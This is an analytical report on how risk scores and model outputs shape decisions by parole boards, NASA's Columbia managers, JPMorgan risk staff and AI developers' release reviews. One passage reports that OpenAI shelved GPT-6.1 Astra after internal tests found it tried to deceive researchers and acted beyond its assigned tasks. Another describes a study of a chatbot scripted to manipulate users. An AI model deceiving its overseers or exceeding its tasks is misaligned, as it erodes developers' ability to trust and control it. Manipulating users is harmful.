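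Civio searched an official database for 2024 rulings that mention the table and found 250, from 19 provincial courts. In 206 of them, the court relied on the table's result to decide the case, and 37 of those rulings went against the treatment board's recommendation. The courts refused release in 169 rulings because the table put the risk between high and maximum. Some courts refused release even when the board supported it and the result was "normal", because they considered a normal risk unacceptable too.

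These figures do not show how often courts follow the table in general, because the search could find only published rulings that mention it and would have missed courts that ignored the number. The cases are also appeals, so they are probably more contentious than the average application. The 37 rulings do show that a number the board considered and set aside can decide the case at the next stage.

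The provincial court relies on the table more than the treatment board does because it knows less about the prisoner. The board works with people who see the prisoner every week, while a judge has a file that gives the score in full but reduces a year of observations to a few paragraphs. The judge may be right to give the table more weight, since people should rely more on a number when their own estimates are less accurate. But the judge also has the board's recommendation, which already takes the table into account. A court that overrules the board because of the table is in effect reversing a judgement about the same evidence with less information.

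Prosecutors add to the score's influence. Carlos García Castaño, who coordinates legal aid for prisoners in Madrid, told Civio that they continually cite the table in their reports to the courts. Daniel Amelang, another lawyer, described rulings that count one fact several times. For example, a court may cite both a prisoner's foreign nationality and his high-risk score, even though the score is high because he is a foreigner.

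The duty to give special reasons helps here because it can bring a member's private information to the court. Suppose the retired probation officer from the hypothetical parole board sat on a treatment board and persuaded it to release the burglar despite a high score. The board would have to write down that the burglar's brother had died and why that mattered, and the judge could weigh this information.

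When a board has to explain only decisions that depart from the score, one member's concern about a prisoner can go unrecorded if her colleagues support release because of a favourable score. A board's own good reasons for refusing release also go unrecorded if it cites the score because that is less work. One former prisoner, whom Civio calls Borja, received refusals that listed reasons such as the length of his sentence, followed by the letters "TVR" (the name of the risk table) and an unexplained number. The provincial court in Madrid later granted him release despite his bad result on the table, because he had served enough of his sentence, had no record of misconduct and took part in prison activities. If the board had a better reason for refusing him, a report built around the table would have hidden it from the court. Requiring boards to justify agreement with the score as well would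 address this problem but create more paperwork.

The duty also makes contradicting the table more work, and riskier, than following it. A board member with forty files needs one line to follow the table but a page to contradict it. If she contradicts it and the prisoner absconds, her reasons are on record, while a colleague who followed the table can point to a number. This gives treatment boards a motive to agree with the table whether or not they believe it, though nobody has measured how much it affects them.

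### Ninety-five per cent agreement in Catalonia

RisCanvi, the Catalan tool, has a much better statistical basis than the TVR, and staff update a prisoner's answers as his circumstances change. Euronews (2024) reports that it directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. Staff interview prisoners and enter the answers, and the software rates the risk of each of five outcomes, such as violent reoffending or failing to return from leave, as low, medium or high. About a hundred staff members, called validators, then decide whether the risk level fits the information.

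AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, as saying that validators chose the same risk level as the software "in 95% of cases, if not more". He also said the result guides decisions without binding them, so a prisoner can be let out despite a high-risk result or kept in despite a low one. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, takes the agreement as a sign that staff mostly accept the software's result by default.

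The figure supports several other readings at least as well. It concerns the risk level, not the decision on release, so a board could accept every level and still decide releases on other grounds. The validators also see the software's level before they choose their own, and nobody records what they would have chosen without it. Staff can also influence the software's level, because they decide how to score items such as a prisoner's attitude, and an interviewer who thinks a man is dangerous may score him accordingly. The software's level would then match the staff's because their opinion was part of its input. The figure is also an estimate that Camps gave in an interview, not a published statistic.

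Data on accuracy help a little. An official 2014 report found that RisCanvi had rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the medium and high ratings were followed by no new offence. These three figures are consistent if about 11% of the prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, 110 would then reoffend. About 85 of them would have had a medium or high rating, as would about 383 of the 890 who did not reoffend.

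A 95% agreement rate leaves little room for human correction. If the validators disagreed with 5% of the software's ratings, they changed 50 in 1,000. Even if every change lowered the rating of somebody who would not have reoffended, 333 such people would have kept a medium or high rating. Validators who accepted a medium or high rating as a sign of above-average risk were still reading it correctly, because prisoners with those ratings had an 18% chance of reoffending, against 11% for prisoners overall. The report's detailed figures on RisCanvi come from only 410 prisoners, and officials have since changed the tool.

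Even specialists misread these numbers, and a board member with ten minutes for each file is unlikely to read them more accurately. AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of medium- and high-risk prisoners who reoffended, but it is the share of reoffenders who had been rated medium or high risk. The Eticas Foundation states that 42.7% of prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend, but that figure is almost certainly the share of non-reoffenders who had been rated medium or high risk.

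Staff who use the tool describe a more modest role for it. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, held focus groups with professionals, who could not foresee a fully automated system. They valued the software for training, making assessments more uniform and double-checking difficult cases. That would make the 95% less worrying, provided the double-checking happens in the other 5%.

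In many cases, prisoners have no current rating to follow. Staff are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most prisoners' records, and complete assessments were reliably available only near the end of the sentence. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Singh and Castillo also cite a 2024 audit that found a high rate of missed reoffenders, and more false alarms for one nationality group than the other. A validator's agreement can therefore mean different things for different prisoners, and these differences are not visible in the 95% average.

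Prisoners have little opportunity to challenge their risk ratings. AlgorithmWatch explains that judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker and the software as one of the things it considered. That is legally correct, but it means a rating may never face a direct challenge, even though validators almost always accept it and it then shapes the reports that judges read.

The rating can also affect the outcome it predicts. Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, describes an instruction that the Catalan prison service issued in 2019 because prisoners with a high risk of reoffending were often reaching the end of their sentences without gradual release. Research in Catalonia had found less reoffending among people who left prison in stages. Those people were probably less likely to reoffend to begin with, which explains at least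 part of the difference. But if gradual release does help, refusing it because of a high score makes the prisoner more likely to reoffend, as the score predicted.

### A score that can prevent the hearing

Louisiana's parole law makes a low-risk score a condition of release. The score comes from a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* reports that state officials and university researchers built it with a federal grant to identify which prisoners most needed counselling, treatment or job training. A high score was originally a reason to give a prisoner more help. The parole board began to receive the scores in 2018.

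Under the statute reproduced in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), a prisoner's risk score could change the number of votes he needed for parole. A panel of three could grant parole by two votes to one if he had a low-risk score and met several other conditions. Otherwise all three had to agree. If each member independently had a 70% chance of favouring release, he would get parole 78% of the time by majority vote and 34% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous. A change of label from low to moderate could therefore more than halve his chances without changing any member's opinion of him.

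Members differed in how they used the score. Some refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, according to former members whom ProPublica interviewed. Tony Marabella, a former judge, gave more weight to a prisoner's conduct and the courses he had completed. At a hearing in 2021, the warden told the board how hard Alonzo Allen, who had a moderate score, had worked to overcome his addictions. Board member Alvin Roche' then asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not broken his parole. The board had heard and acted on information that the score left out, but one success does not show that its judgment is more accurate than the score, since many people with a moderate score would stay out of trouble.

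In 2024 the Louisiana Legislature removed that possibility with *Senate Bill No. 5*, which made unanimous votes the general rule and a low-risk score a condition of parole itself. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, had the same score as Allen and a similar criminal history. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible. ProPublica reports that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although some of them were ineligible for other reasons. Most factors in the score, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, are in the past, and none reflects what a prisoner has done in prison to change.

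Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, which incorporates amendments from 2025, still allows a panel to grant parole "only if" the prisoner has a low-risk designation and meets the other conditions, and it gives members no power to override the score. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 425 (HB 280)* (2026) lists a low-risk determination among the existing requirements for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a review of the 2026 session by a group that helps former prisoners, describes several smaller reforms but no repeal. The requirement mainly affects people who were in prison before Louisiana abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024. The board's own regulations, in a September 2024 version on Justia, still stated that members "will consider" the score, as if it were one factor among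 many.

The number of people released on parole in Louisiana has fallen sharply. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) compares the first two years of Governor Jeff Landry's term, which began in January 2024, with the two years before it. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714 and paroles from 858 to 185. At the board's old rate of 48%, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles. Fewer hearings therefore account for about three-quarters of the fall, and the board's greater reluctance to grant parole accounts for the rest.

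It is impossible to say how much of this is due to TIGER. The same law tripled how long a prisoner must keep a clean disciplinary record, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. The board's director also says that reforms in 2017 had temporarily enlarged the pool of eligible prisoners, and that the remaining cases are more serious. The only direct count comes from ProPublica, which reports that the score led to at least 70 canceled hearings in the first four and a half months.

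Supporters of the law argued that it would spare the board hopeless applications and leave more time for deserving ones. That is a reasonable use of a score in principle, but hearings had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023, and a fixed cut-off also excludes cases like Allen's. The prisoners it excludes will still be released eventually, unless they die in prison or are serving life sentences. In Louisiana, 40.3% of people who served their full sentences reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2% of parolees. The board presumably chose the better risks for parole, so the gap is weak evidence of what would happen if it released more people.

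In Louisiana, a single parole board member who distrusts a favourable risk score can block a release, but the board cannot release someone with an unfavourable score, even if all seven members distrust it. In July 2025, Tyrone Charles, who was 30 years into a 50-year sentence for armed robbery, appeared before a panel of three. Two members voted to release him, but the third, Steve Prator, voted against, which kept him in prison.

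### The four scores compared

| | Legal force of the score | Who must justify a departure | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's forecasts | Extra information for a board that must use its own discretion | Berk mentions no such duty | Releases with and without a forecast, and later arrests |
| Spain's risk table | Not binding, but the board must report it to the court | A treatment board that contradicts the table | Court rulings that mention the table, and interviews |
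| RisCanvi | Not binding | AlgorithmWatch mentions no such duty | An official's estimate of agreement |
| TIGER since August 2024 | A low score is a condition of parole | Nobody, because the board cannot depart from a moderate or high score | Hearings and paroles, before and after several changes at once |

A score's legal force does not reliably indicate how much it influences decisions. Neither the Spanish table nor RisCanvi is binding, yet provincial courts have used the table to overrule people who know the prisoner, and reviewers almost always leave RisCanvi's levels unchanged. Pennsylvania board members were equally free to depart from their forecasts and seem to have disregarded many of them. They had other scores for comparison, training in the new one, and a label that marked some forecasts as weak. Spanish courts usually have a single percentage, and few judges can be expected to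 know where it comes from. These differences may explain why the scores' influence varied, but the four systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to establish this.

TIGER is the only one of the four that clearly makes the members' knowledge useless, and it does so by law rather than through any psychological effect. A parole officer who knew that a moderate-risk prisoner's criminal associates had all died would have nowhere to say so. For the other three, crowding out would have to happen in a meeting, and none of the studies recorded one. Berk had decisions but no votes or minutes. The Catalan estimate and the Spanish rulings cover only what happened after the staff had finished their discussions. Gordaliza's remark about whitewash comes closest to an observation of a board at work, but it describes how her colleagues use the number after they have made up their minds and doesn't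 show whether the number influenced them earlier.

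## Case reports from shuttle safety, bank risk and AI release decisions

Official inquiries can recover what people said in a meeting and what happened to it afterwards, which the parole studies could not. Investigators can demand emails, logs and tapes that academics would not normally see. Two of the best-documented cases involve model outputs from before modern AI. One concerns an equation for damage to the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, which engineers derived from a 1966 formula. The other concerns a bank's statistical measure of how much its traders might lose.

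### A model that predicted a hole

The space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, which left them about two weeks to work out whether the wing could survive the heat of re-entry. The wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, and *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) spent months reconstructing who had known what.

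The review body was NASA's Mission Management Team, which ran the flight under its chair, Linda Ham. A separate group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, studied the strike. Its Boeing members used a model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρt^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ is its density, and V is its speed at right angles to the tile. V* is the speed at which debris breaks the tile's coating, and S and ρt are the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth.

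Engineers had tested the Crater equation on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Its speed, density and proportions were within the equation's validated limits, but its 6-inch diameter was three times the maximum. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers used Crater anyway because it gave a quick answer. More suitable programs existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them.

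Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction partly because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in the tests with small debris, so they regarded it as conservative. The equation also ignores the denser, much stronger lower layer of each tile, and they concluded that the foam would have stopped there.

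Both reasons were sensible but incomplete. A model that overstates the damage from a very small piece may understate the damage from a very large one, and nobody had tested this model on a piece close to this size. The stronger layer would have reduced the damage, but nobody had calculated by how much.

The engineers treated the front edge of the wing in a similar way. Its carbon panels had their own equation, calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice. According to that equation, debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the panels could withstand impacts up to that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further. The foam had in fact critically damaged the front edge, according to the accident board's findings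 as Spaceflight Now reproduces them.

For the panels, this was under-reliance because the engineers rejected a correct output. But the same findings describe Crater and NASA's other tools as inadequate for judging debris damage, so its prediction deserved little weight in either direction. The proper response to a model so far outside its range was to look for better evidence, which the engineers tried to do.

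The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and privately doubted that it suited such a large piece of foam. More experienced analysts in California had handled this work until that month, but he did not consult them.

### From forty minutes to three

The Debris Assessment Team presented its results at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters described five damage scenarios and stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range of its test data.

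Their slides were less clear. One was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" and gave the difference in size between the foam and the test pieces only in its last line. Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information, suggested that the title should have ended "Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

That briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later, McCormack summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. Earlier in the meeting, another manager had mentioned telling the crew that there were no concerns about the strike.

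The transcript shows how the uncertainty disappeared from the discussion. McCormack called Crater the "official evaluation tool". He said the analysis was incomplete, and that the size of the foam and where it had hit were very uncertain. The tiles might have significant damage, he said, but the team did not expect the heat to burn through. Ham asked whether this meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace after landing, and McCormack agreed. When she asked what he meant by significant damage, he described losing an entire tile or more. She asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a delay in preparing the shuttle for its next flight, and he agreed again. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, then said he saw no danger. Some people on the telephone line could not hear him, so Ham repeated his view and invited questions. Nobody asked a technical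 question, and the official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the foam.

McCormack had acknowledged the uncertainty, but Ham's questions invited him to confirm a conclusion, which became simpler each time he did. He did not say that Crater had predicted a hole through the tile, or that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris in the tests. The conclusion was eventually reduced to "no safety-of-flight issue", a phrase with no number in it. A review body can therefore lose uncertainty just as easily when it replaces scores with words.

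Ham had also received a clear written objection. Two days earlier, she had asked colleagues by email whether they could say that foam was too light to ever endanger the shuttle. Lambert Austin, a senior manager, answered "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Nobody mentioned his objection when the team discussed the strike on 24 January.

### The requests for images

The engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the US military could have tried to take. NASA and contractor staff made three requests. The head of the group that reviews launch film asked a shuttle manager on 17 January. On 21 January, a contractor's manager telephoned Austin, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed a request to his own department.

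On the morning of 22 January, the military began to plan for the images. Ham then asked several managers whether anybody had a "requirement" for them. None of the managers had one, and she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers learned only that their request had been refused, and did not realise that the refusal was partly a response to somebody else's request. A manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need", a term most of the team could not explain when investigators asked. The team had to show that the damage was serious before it could get the images it needed to find that out. Rocha wrote an email that described the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" and printed it for a colleague, but never sent it. He said later that he did not want to bypass his superiors.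 On 23 January the team considered adding a slide about the images to its presentation, but decided against it.

The Crater model did not cause the managers' lack of concern. Some of them had decided on 17 January, before anyone ran it, that the strike was harmless. They had recently accepted that foam loss was not a reason to delay a flight, and deciding otherwise now would have delayed the next one. Schomburg pointed out that two or three earlier strikes by pieces this large had only gouged a few tiles. This is weak evidence, because even three harmless strikes are statistically compatible with a 63% risk of disaster per strike.

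However, the management team's conclusion that the strike was not a safety issue then became a reason not to seek new evidence. On 29 January, William Readdy, a senior NASA official, discussed a further offer of military images. He accepted it, but only as a low priority, and nobody took the images. The documents contain no clearer example of crowding out, because Readdy gave the team's conclusion as his reason for not pressing harder for information that could have corrected it.

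The dissent also faded among the engineers. On 26 January Rocha talked to two Boeing analysts about the last damage scenario, found their confidence reassuring, and reported that the scenario posed no danger. The next day a manager asked him and several colleagues whether they agreed with the completed analysis, and they all said yes. Most of the engineers involved still wanted the images, but the answer gave the manager no hint that they thought the analysis needed better data.

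Robert Daugherty, an engineer at another NASA centre, used a simulator to study a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group, including Rocha, but shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few colleagues.

Ham had said there was little anyone could do about damage in orbit. If she was right, even worrying images could not have helped this flight. NASA later studied the question for the accident board and concluded that a rescue was challenging but feasible. Technicians working around the clock could have had another shuttle, *Atlantis*, ready by 10 February, and *Columbia*'s crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February. But NASA would have had to confirm the damage before 22 January, the day it cancelled the request. The request of 17 January might have been early enough for that, but Rocha's, made late on 21 January, was probably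 too late.

The investigators knew how the flight had ended, which makes every warning look more obvious than it was at the time. Aware of this problem, they had a psychologist brief them on hindsight bias. The emails, logs and transcripts are less prone to it than the interviews, because people produced them before anyone knew the outcome. The engineers' later explanations for their silence, including fear of ridicule, should be treated with more caution. Nobody carried out a similar inquiry into the earlier flights on which foam struck the shuttle without serious harm. Engineers may also have worried during those flights and left emails unsent, and managers who thought the foam strikes were not dangerous would have been right.

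### A bank changes its risk model

At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, staff also thought that an alarming figure came from an overly conservative model. Traders in the London branch of the bank's chief investment office had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank lost $6.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). Compliance Week reports that the US Senate's inquiry lasted nine months and covered nearly 90,000 documents, including emails and transcripts of phone calls.

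The figure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, for example one in 20. It doesn't measure how large the losses on those days could be. The bank had set limits on VaR, and the office went over them in January 2012.

A limit of this kind can be used to start a discussion. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said that a breach should lead to "a conversation about the situation", not an automatic freeze on trading. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes this from the Senate report, along with the finding that there were few emails or calls in which anyone asked whether the trading strategy made sense.

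Traders, risk staff and analysts instead attacked the accuracy of the risk figures, according to a passage by the Senate investigators reproduced in Common Dreams (2013). Analysts decided that the existing VaR model overstated the risk, and the office hurriedly adopted another in late January, while it was still in breach. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the new model cut the reported figure by about half and ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything.

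Suppose a new model halves the VaR of every position. Traders can then double their positions before reaching the same limit. If the old model correctly predicted that losses would exceed its figure one day in 20, and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the new figure about one day in five. A risk committee could detect this within a few months by counting those days, but this office's position could grow a great deal in that time. The bank went back to the old model in May, after finding that the new one depended on manual data entry and contained formula errors.

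A bank can legitimately switch to a model that gives a lower risk figure, because some models overstate risk and using them leads to worse decisions. The case against JPMorgan rests on the timing of its model change and on what its staff wrote. Dawn reports that the Senate inquiry found emails in which a quantitative engineer explained how he could rearrange the bank's modelling to mask the growing risk.

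Breaches had also become so routine that they were easy to blame on the limits themselves. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* counts 330 in the first four months of 2012, or about four every working day. The Senate investigators found that staff reported the breaches regularly, and that managers mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit.

Raising a limit and changing a model both take the breach off a committee's agenda. To raise a limit, somebody has to accept openly that the bank will take more risk. A new model can also let the bank take more risk while looking like a technical improvement. Even the bank's federal regulator, which knew about both the breaches and the new model, raised no concerns at the time.

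At JPMorgan, people with an interest in the result could change how the bank calculated the figure. The lower figure then removed an occasion when someone else might have asked about the trades. This is a different problem from a score that makes a parole board member doubt what she knows.

### One AI model, several scores

AI developers and testers also choose how to produce the figures that describe a new model, and those choices can change the figures substantially. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. The OpenAI model is almost nine points behind when both use the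 standard setup, but someone who sees only the 100% and 79% figures will think it is well ahead.

The higher score is legitimate. MindStudio explains that the adapted setup for the earlier GPT-6 Astra preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. If the finished product does this too, the adapted test may better predict how the model will perform in use. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 99.9%. On the same page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

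The score a committee needs depends on what it has to decide. Safety reviewers who want to know what a determined user could get a model to do should look at the highest score that any reasonable setup produces. A customer choosing between two models needs both scores from the same setup. A single percentage on a slide could mislead either of them.

An index that combines many tests can also hide differences. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its staff also grade AI models on tasks from their own work, such as graphic design and planning research.

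| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, all subjects | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Claude Fable 5.1: 164 |
| Epoch's index, software engineering | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Claude Fable 5.1: 167 |
| Epoch's own work, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% |
| Epoch's own work, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% | Claude Fable 5.2: 79% |

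Lee reports the index scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but a company that wanted a programming assistant would have had reason to prefer the model with the lower total.

The newer models also roughly tied on the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra fell 17 points behind when staff graded the models' work by hand. None of the six models in that comparison met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

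Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why test scores differ from performance on real work. Test designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Real tasks also require a model to find the context itself. Hand grading also has weaknesses. It reflects one employer's tasks and its staff's tastes, so a hospital or a law firm might rank the same two models differently.

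A broader set of tests does not remove the problem. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering. If all 11 fields count equally, each contributes about 9% of the total score, so a model can fail badly in one and still come first.

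The people who read and graded a model's answers know what kinds of mistakes led to a score of 65%, which is information that the committee approving the model lacks. If the committee receives only the index, two models will look almost the same to it, and nothing in the figure will prompt a member to ask the graders what they noticed.

### Who decides on a release

The large developers have published rules about who receives safety results. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the evidence, makes a recommendation and records its reasoning. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to release a model. If they approve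 the release, they must give the board the test report and the feedback they received from staff.

Both versions are older than the decisions discussed below, and the companies may have changed the details since. But in both, as at NASA, the decision-makers depend on a summary by the people who did the analysis. A written objection attached to the report is less likely to be lost than one that somebody has to remember to mention. Under either arrangement, the public can't see whether anyone objected, because the records stay inside the company.

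OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can stop a launch. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks it handles without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, explained that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026).

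The phrase about a bar suggests that release required evidence that the model was safe enough, whereas the *Columbia* engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger. The public accounts give little detail about how the reviewers reached their conclusion. The model may have missed a fixed threshold, in which case there was perhaps little to discuss. Or the reviewers may have found its scores acceptable overall until someone who had read the test transcripts persuaded the others that the deception was serious. The scores would have affected deliberation very differently in these two cases, but the announcement would have been the same.

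Anthropic made the opposite kind of decision in November 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The problem is similar to the one with Crater, since a test that has worked on weaker models may stop working on a much stronger one. No single score can settle the question, because the company has to judge what a mixture of test results implies about something it cannot safely try out. A label of "not crossed" could apply to a model nowhere near the threshold or to one the experts disagreed about.

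If Mythos 5.2 turns out to be more dangerous than Anthropic thought, investigators may publish the emails and show whether a biologist on the staff had disagreed. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is unlikely to be investigated in the same way, because people outside the company have little reason to look into an unreleased model. The decision may be a good example of reviewers using evaluation results well, but other review bodies cannot learn how they did it without a record of the meeting.

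## Procedures that protect independent judgement

A board can protect its members' judgement by recording what they think before they see a score. It also needs this record to learn how the score affects them. Before the meeting, each member reads the file without the score and writes down a decision, an estimate of the risk, their reasons, and any relevant information missing from the file. A secretary releases the score only after collecting all the sheets.

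Forensic examiners have a similar procedure called sequential unmasking, in which they record their reading of the evidence before they see information that could bias it. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends an expanded version for mental health experts, because being aware of a bias is not enough to correct it.

On a parole board, the sheets address both anchoring and silence. Members write down their estimates before they see the score, so it cannot influence those estimates. The hypothetical probation officer also writes down the brother's death before she sees the score or hears a colleague cite it, either of which could give her a reason to keep quiet.

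Some of the evidence for these procedures comes from groups that did not use AI. In the experiment that Minson and Mueller describe, pairs who talked before committing to a figure were less accurate than the average of two people's separate estimates.

Separate estimates also let a board count the score only once. If seven members and the score are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the score should get one-eighth of the weight, rather than the half it gets when every member moves halfway towards it. Members who have read the same file will share some errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the score's errors are independent of theirs, the right weight for the score rises to about 36%.

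### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts the quick acceptance of an answer, such as a checklist or a doctor's diagnostic time-out. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

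| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy unchanged. When the AI was wrong, people under forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Judging by the averages, they also found the right ingredient slightly less often when the AI was correct, about 67% of the time against 72%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for slowing people down than for having them record a first view specifically.

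Participants found the system with forcing more complex, and its benefit depended on whether they enjoyed demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, people who did got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

Newer results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them. Timely warnings reduced how often people went along with the manipulation from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to reply to each warning in writing, the researchers detected no benefit over giving no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so a modest benefit is still possible. The paper also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to counteract a biased AI.

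*Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. Board members who fill in the same form forty times a day could easily start filling it in without thinking.

It might help committee members to record their judgement of each factor in a case separately. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, asked people to predict whether applicants would get a place on a graduate course, using cases that were hard for both people and the AI. Participants judged how much each part of an application helped or hurt, then discussed with an AI the parts on which they differed. They made better predictions, and relied on the AI more appropriately, than people who saw a recommendation with a standard explanation. The study was exploratory, and a parole board cannot discuss a case with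 a risk score. But separate entries for a prisoner's record, conduct and release plans would show a board where its members disagree.

### Whether a written view hardens

A member who has written down "release, 35%" may defend that figure even when the AI's score is based on better information. This would be under-reliance, and there are signs of it. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, but gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When one AI's answer matched a team's wrong first answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. A board member's mistaken first view may therefore be hardest to correct when the score supports it.

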